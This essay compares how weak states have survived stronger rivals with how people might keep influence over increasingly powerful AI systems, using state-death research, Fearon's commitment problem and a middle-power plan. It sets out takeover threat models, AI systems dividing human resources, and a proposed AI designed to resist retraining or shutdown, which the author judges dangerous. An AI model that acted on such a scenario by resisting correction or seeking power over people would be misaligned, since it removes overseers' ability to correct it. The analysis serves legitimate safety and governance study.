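Anthropic could at least ask a court to review what the Pentagon had done. States have no court above them that can enforce its rulings. The International Court of Justice can rule on a disputed border, but it has no police, so if a strong state ignores the ruling, other governments must decide whether to act. People would be in a similar position if AI-run firms and agencies became strong enough to ignore courts and voters. Weak states have lived without such protection for centuries, and political scientists have counted how many survived.

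### How states have died

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Most states that died were conquered and annexed, but a long occupation can also count. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) counts Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths after the American invasions, although their borders did not change.

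From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The totals depend on which states and deaths researchers include. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the 2004 article, counts 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, including 35 violent deaths, or 17 percent of all states. Fazal's *State Death* (2008) finds that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, partly because many small German and Italian states became parts of larger ones.

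Fazal used event history analysis to find out why some states died and others survived. This method follows each state year by year and estimates how each factor changes the chance that a surviving state dies that year. She compared buffer states, which lie between two rivals, with all other states, and controlled for each state's power and alliances and for changes after 1945. According to the student notes, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently in a given year, while power and alliances made no clear difference.

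Two rivals may both be content to leave the country between them alone, but each would be worse off if the other seized it. Because neither can guarantee that it won't seize the country, each has a reason to move first. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 after fighting both China and Russia over the region. Between 1772 and 1795, before Fazal's data begin, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves in three steps.

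Poland also shows why power predicts survival so poorly. In 1772 it was one of the largest countries in Europe, but its size made it more attractive to conquer, and its army could not hold off three neighbours. A far weaker state with no rivals around it might never face an attack.

Trade alone did not protect weak states. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had commercial treaties with powers such as Britain and France lost their independence more often than states in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Punjab and Nagpur, never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed all three. Britain may have withheld missions from places it already hoped to take, so the missions may not have protected any state. Even so, these cases count against relying on contracts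 alone to keep people safe from stronger AI agents.

### The decline of conquest since 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. The student notes put the yearly risk at about 6 percent of its earlier level.

Fazal credits a norm against conquest for the survival of weak states. Under this shared rule, states may not take one another's territory by force. The United States, which came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies and wanted no more land, helped write the rule into the United Nations Charter. Newly independent states repeated it in the founding documents of their regional organisations. Some governments obey because they believe in the rule, others because they fear punishment or a wider war. Nuclear weapons and growing trade made conquest less attractive over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the norm contributed. O'Mahoney puts more weight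 on a broader change, in which war itself stopped being a legitimate way to settle disputes.

The norm also covers less than it seems to. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. A strong state can also control a weak one without moving the border. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land. Hungary kept its seat at the United Nations and its formal authority, but it could not leave the Soviet alliance. Under AI agents, people could similarly keep every office and title but have little influence.

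In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) expands the definition of a state to include "territorial contenders", groups such as the government of Somaliland that control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), he finds that deaths became rarer after 1945 only among these contenders. This is odd, because a norm between recognised states should mainly protect those states. Lemke studied only the developing world, and he shows that the earlier finding about the norm disappears when developed countries are excluded. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from a few regions, such as Western Europe, that became safer for several reasons at once.

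Lemke's definition of death is also wider than Fazal's. Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, points out that Lemke's includes cases where a contender replaces a government, and asks where such a definition should stop. Because the two researchers count different sets of deaths, their results do not directly contradict each other.

They agree that buffer states, which lie between rivals, die more often than other states. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of Lemke's book, finds strong support for this and also finds that buffers lose more wars. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, had looked to territorial disputes for an explanation, but Lemke found no sign that such disputes cause both buffer status and death. He also found no link between a state's strength and its survival. The evidence that being a buffer is dangerous is therefore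 stronger than the evidence that the norm protects states.

How firmly other states enforce the norm against conquest has depended on who breaks it. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but they did not go to war with a nuclear power. Fazal warned in 2008 that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. If people relied on a similar norm among AI systems, it would protect them least from the strongest systems.

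### Why a promise may not hold

Wars destroy lives and property, so two sides that know roughly who would win could both do better by dividing the prize accordingly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve to get a better deal. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

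In Fearon's model, one side is growing stronger. Each year it demands a share of whatever is at stake, and the declining side accepts or fights. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. Suppose AI systems are the rising side and people are the declining side. A "war" here could be an attempt to shut the systems down. People do better to fight now than to accept even the best offer available if

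δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the chance that AI would win a conflict this year, p₂ is its chance from next year on, and c is what a conflict would cost people, measured in years of everything at stake. The factor δ is the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today.

If p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.8, δ = 0.9, and each side would lose one year's benefits by fighting, the left side of the condition is 0.52 and the right side is 0.01, so people would fight. The table gives the total value of three outcomes, on a scale where having everything forever is worth 10.

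| Outcome | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict this year | 7 | 1 |
| Permanent division, 80 percent to people | 8 | 2 |
| People get everything this year, then a new bargain each year | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Both sides prefer the permanent division to a conflict. But from next year AI could demand 90 percent, and people would be too weak to refuse. AI can promise now not to do this, but nothing would make it keep the promise. Even if AI gave people everything this year, they would get only a tenth every year after that. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

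A slower shift makes peace possible. If AI's chance of winning rose from 20 to 80 percent over eleven years, slowly at first and faster later, AI could avoid a conflict by leaving people nearly everything until the shift was complete, but people would still end up with only a tenth. The absence of conflict would therefore not show that people had kept their influence.

People might also give in because they depend on AI too heavily to fight. In this example they would give in if they stood to lose more than seven years' benefits in a conflict, which is possible if AI runs the hospitals and the power grid. The model also treats people as a single player, although the few who could order a shutdown may have different interests from everyone else.

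Powell (2006) shows that a commitment problem underlies several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately, including surprise attacks when striking first gives an advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the same problem might lead a country to attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that is generally far more capable than people. People could therefore be harmed by a commitment problem between governments before any AI system had enough power to bargain for itself.

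### What can hold a promise in place

In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota, who with their allies had made the army's forts on one western trail too difficult to hold. Prospectors found gold in the hills in 1874, and by then the Lakota could no longer resist the army as effectively. Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Lakota were owed compensation, but it did not return the land.

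If people have more leverage over AI now than they will later, a promise that AI systems will share their wealth would last beyond that shift only if something besides goodwill upheld it. Fearon points out that a rising side can gain by limiting its own strength, since this may save it from an attack. European powers once practised "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some as well. AI-run firms could similarly leave chip factories and power stations under separate human control. That control would give people more strength in a later dispute than a written assurance would.

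Weak parties have to be careful about concessions that leave them less able to resist later demands. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland hand over some tiny islands near Leningrad, among other territory. The islands were worth little to the Finns, but they feared that Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more. A government that gave up its power to disconnect data centres in return for a yearly payment would take a similar risk, because it would have less leverage if the payments stopped.

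### How weak states have defended themselves

Finland refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939, and the Soviet Union attacked. The Finns lost the war and about a tenth of their territory, but they inflicted so many casualties that Stalin settled for less than the whole country. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in without a fight and lost their independence in 1940. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Resistance can also help after a defeat. According to Fazal, about half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

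A weak state can deter invaders by making conquest difficult or unrewarding, which works best when the invader needs the population to cooperate. An occupier that wants taxes, harvests and working railways loses them if people refuse to work. AI systems that wanted only land and electricity would lose much less that way, unless people could still damage or withhold them.

Other weak states have played rivals off against each other. Stalin had communist Yugoslavia expelled from his alliance of parties in 1948 and seemed ready to bring down its government. The United States and its allies sent food, money and weapons, even though Yugoslavia remained communist, because they preferred it to be independent of the Soviet Union. In 1955 Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Belgrade to repair relations. Each side knew that Yugoslavia could turn to the other. Customers have a modest version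 of this option when two AI companies compete for them, but they lose it if the companies merge or stop needing customers.

Weak states can also try to limit strong ones through shared institutions. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) reports that small states prefer organisations with many members because these reduce differences in power, make diplomacy easier and constrain large states. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a state that has just won a major war might agree to this. It can expect its lead to shrink, and by accepting limits on its power and giving weaker states a voice, it gets an international order they will support after it has declined. The United States did this in Western Europe after 1945, above all through the NATO alliance, whose members decide by consensus.

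This argument applies poorly to AI. The United States had reason to make concessions in 1945 because its relative power was near its peak. An AI system that expected to grow much stronger would have reason to wait, and to accept only rules it could later escape. Developers and governments are now closer to the position the United States was in, since they have great power over AI systems and may lose it. Even a well-designed institution may leave the strong a way out, such as the veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

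Robert Keohane's *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) distinguishes states that can shape the international system alone from those that can do so only through alliances and international organisations. Iceland, which has no army, used NATO in this way. In 1975 it claimed fishing rights up to 200 miles from its coast and cut the nets of British trawlers that stayed. Britain sent warships, and Iceland's government then hinted it might close the base at Keflavik, from which NATO tracked Soviet submarines. Other NATO members pressed for a settlement, and by June 1976 Britain had accepted tight limits on its fishing.

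Iceland won because its allies needed one particular place and could not easily replace it. Iceland had little influence over NATO's other decisions. People in a mostly automated economy could likewise win a dispute about something only they control, such as a legal permission or a piece of land, without having much say over the rest of the economy. They would lose even that influence if AI systems found a substitute, as NATO might have done if satellites could have tracked the submarines.

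### A plan to secure terms early

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan in 2026 that combines several of these methods. The plan is for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could leave the United States with nearly all of the world's output and overwhelming military power. But the United States can't be sure of beating China, so for now it needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support.

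In the first stage, the allies would try to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, buy shares in the companies that make it, and build up industries that AI needs, such as robotics and batteries. They would also need a believable alternative in case the United States cut them off, and the only one Forethought sees is selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

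The second stage prepares for the allies falling behind anyway. Before then, they would use their leverage to have superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Forethought thinks the Americans might agree, because conquering their allies is not an important goal for them and the allies could offer cooperation in return.

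Forethought recognises the commitment problem and wants the allies to push constantly for the second stage, because their leverage to secure it will shrink the longer they wait. But for the design to bind the United States, the AI would have to keep refusing even if Americans tried to retrain it, switch it off or build a stronger one. Forethought accepts that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. Outsiders would also find it very hard to verify that the design was binding, because inspecting the software alone could not show who would win a struggle between the AI and everyone trying to overrule it.

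The allies would therefore protect themselves from a strong state by removing the controls that let people correct mistakes in an AI's design. For people in general, this would be a dangerous way to escape domination by one government. Forethought's first stage is much easier to defend.

At that stage, a country that supplies essential chips and openly considers changing sides gives each rival a reason to take control of it before the other does. Its position is close to that of a buffer state, and Taiwan is far more exposed to this danger than Britain is. The allies would have more leverage together than apart, but the United States could offer one of them a good separate deal. A commenter on the plan asked whether the allies would stay united, and the plan has no mechanism to ensure that they do.

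### Whether rivalry between AI systems would protect people

Yugoslavia's experience suggests that people could fare better if several AI systems or AI-run organisations competed and none could dominate the others. Each would have reason to stop a rival from seizing people's land and power stations, because the seizure would make the rival stronger. People could offer their support to whichever treated them best. A system might also report evidence that a rival was cheating, which would help supervisors who can't check much themselves.

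The value of people's support depends on the gap between the rivals. Suppose one AI-run group has 48 units of strength, another has 42, people have 10, and strengths simply add up. People can tip the balance because their help brings the weaker group to 52. Now suppose both groups grow tenfold, to 480 and 420, while people still have 10. Their help would bring the weaker group only to 430, too little to tip the balance. People could therefore lose all their value as allies even if the rivalry stayed just as intense.

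Even while people matter, the rivals may prefer a deal that leaves people worse off. In the original example, the two groups could take people's 10 units and split them equally. They would then have 53 and 47, still six units apart, so neither would have gained on the other. Austria, Prussia and Russia did this to Poland in 1772. They used Polish land as compensation to keep the balance of power among themselves, although that balance was supposed to restrain them. Poland allied with Prussia in 1790, but Prussia joined Russia in the next partition three years later.

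Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without any agreement, so more capable agents might reach settlements with one another without openly negotiating. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* sets out research on how advanced AI systems could avoid conflict with one another, including through peaceful bargaining. This research is valuable because war between such systems could be catastrophic for people. But systems that bargain well could also find it easier to divide what people own among themselves, unless people are party to the bargain.

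If the rivals can't settle, people may be in even more danger. Their 10 units make them useful to either group, but also worth seizing. With those units, the stronger group would lead 58 to 42, and the weaker would lead 52 to 48. Each might leave people alone if it could trust the other to do so, but neither can, and states have died most often in this position.

Some buffer states survive. Siam (now Thailand) lay between British Burma to the west and French Indochina to the east. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of central Siam. Siam stayed independent, though it gave up large territories to both. Fazal finds that buffers last only in rare cases, when something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives. Britain and France had other colonies to defend and wanted to avoid a war over Siam. A similar limit on AI-run groups would have to come from a shared interest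 in leaving people alone or from a force that none of them could overpower.

Rivalry also harms people who take no part in it. Forethought lists several drawbacks of a world with many powers, including a higher risk of war and pressure to race ahead with dangerous technology or to hand power to misaligned AI. Rivals in such a race may also fight over energy and land that people need.

Rivalry combined with outside enforcement looks more promising than rivalry alone. Competing AI companies can expose one another's faults today because courts, customers and regulators act on what they reveal. If nobody else could act, a rival that discovered an abuse might use the information to demand a share of the gains.

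### Where the comparison with states fails

States take decades to grow, so Germany's neighbours could watch its factories and army expand for years before 1914. An AI system can be copied as fast as its owner finds computing power, so a balance between two of them could collapse in weeks. In Fearon's model, large and sudden shifts are the most dangerous because the rising side has no time to appease the declining one. Control over the supply of chips therefore matters more than any comparable control between states.

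AI agents that appear to be rivals may also be copies of the same model. If four competing firms all rent such copies, the agents may behave alike and coordinate easily, whatever the firms intend. A balance of power among them would then protect people less than one would expect from the number of firms.

Governments seldom agree to merge their countries, partly because neither can be sure how the other will behave afterwards. Two AI systems could perhaps build a successor that pursued both their goals in agreed proportions, and check its design together before handing it their resources. This would solve the commitment problem for the two systems but not for people, who could not follow the design or inspect it as quickly. Nobody has shown that AI systems can reliably build and check such a successor, since even their developers can't yet be certain what a system is optimising for.

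People could also benefit from being able to inspect AI systems more closely than a government can inspect a rival's cabinet. In 1904 Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they underestimated its army, and Japan could not correct them without revealing its plans. Developers can examine an AI system's training, run copies of it in tests and compare its behaviour across thousands of situations. If these methods improved enough, people might be able to tell whether a system would keep a promise when it no longer had to, though someone would still have to make sure that nobody retrained it afterwards.

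The greatest difference between people's position and a weak state's is that people make the AI systems, whereas Finland could not choose Stalin's character. In *A Grand Global Collaboration* (2026), Li and Wu propose that governments agree on a constitution that decides whether AI agents are to be altruistic, self-interested or expansionary, because one expansionary system puts pressure on everyone else to build another. They describe AI agents as an emerging society whose members sometimes cooperate, sometimes divide up tasks to avoid competing, and sometimes drive one another into an arms race.

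Li and Wu also propose a regular convention at which people would negotiate with AI society as an equal. They base this partly on a claim that AI systems are already conscious because they act on objectives of their own, which many researchers dispute. A convention could record an agreement, but if AI systems became much stronger, people would have no more power to enforce it than the Lakota had to enforce their treaty in 1877. It is also unclear whether any AI system could sign for all the others, especially those that don't exist yet.

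A shared constitution for how developers build agents avoids much of this difficulty, because people would be making commitments to one another while they still control training, chips and data centres, whereas a weak state usually has to bargain with a neighbour that is already strong. Governments have experience with such agreements, including inspections and penalties. They would still face rivals who hope to gain by cheating, and the small group of people who control training has interests of its own.
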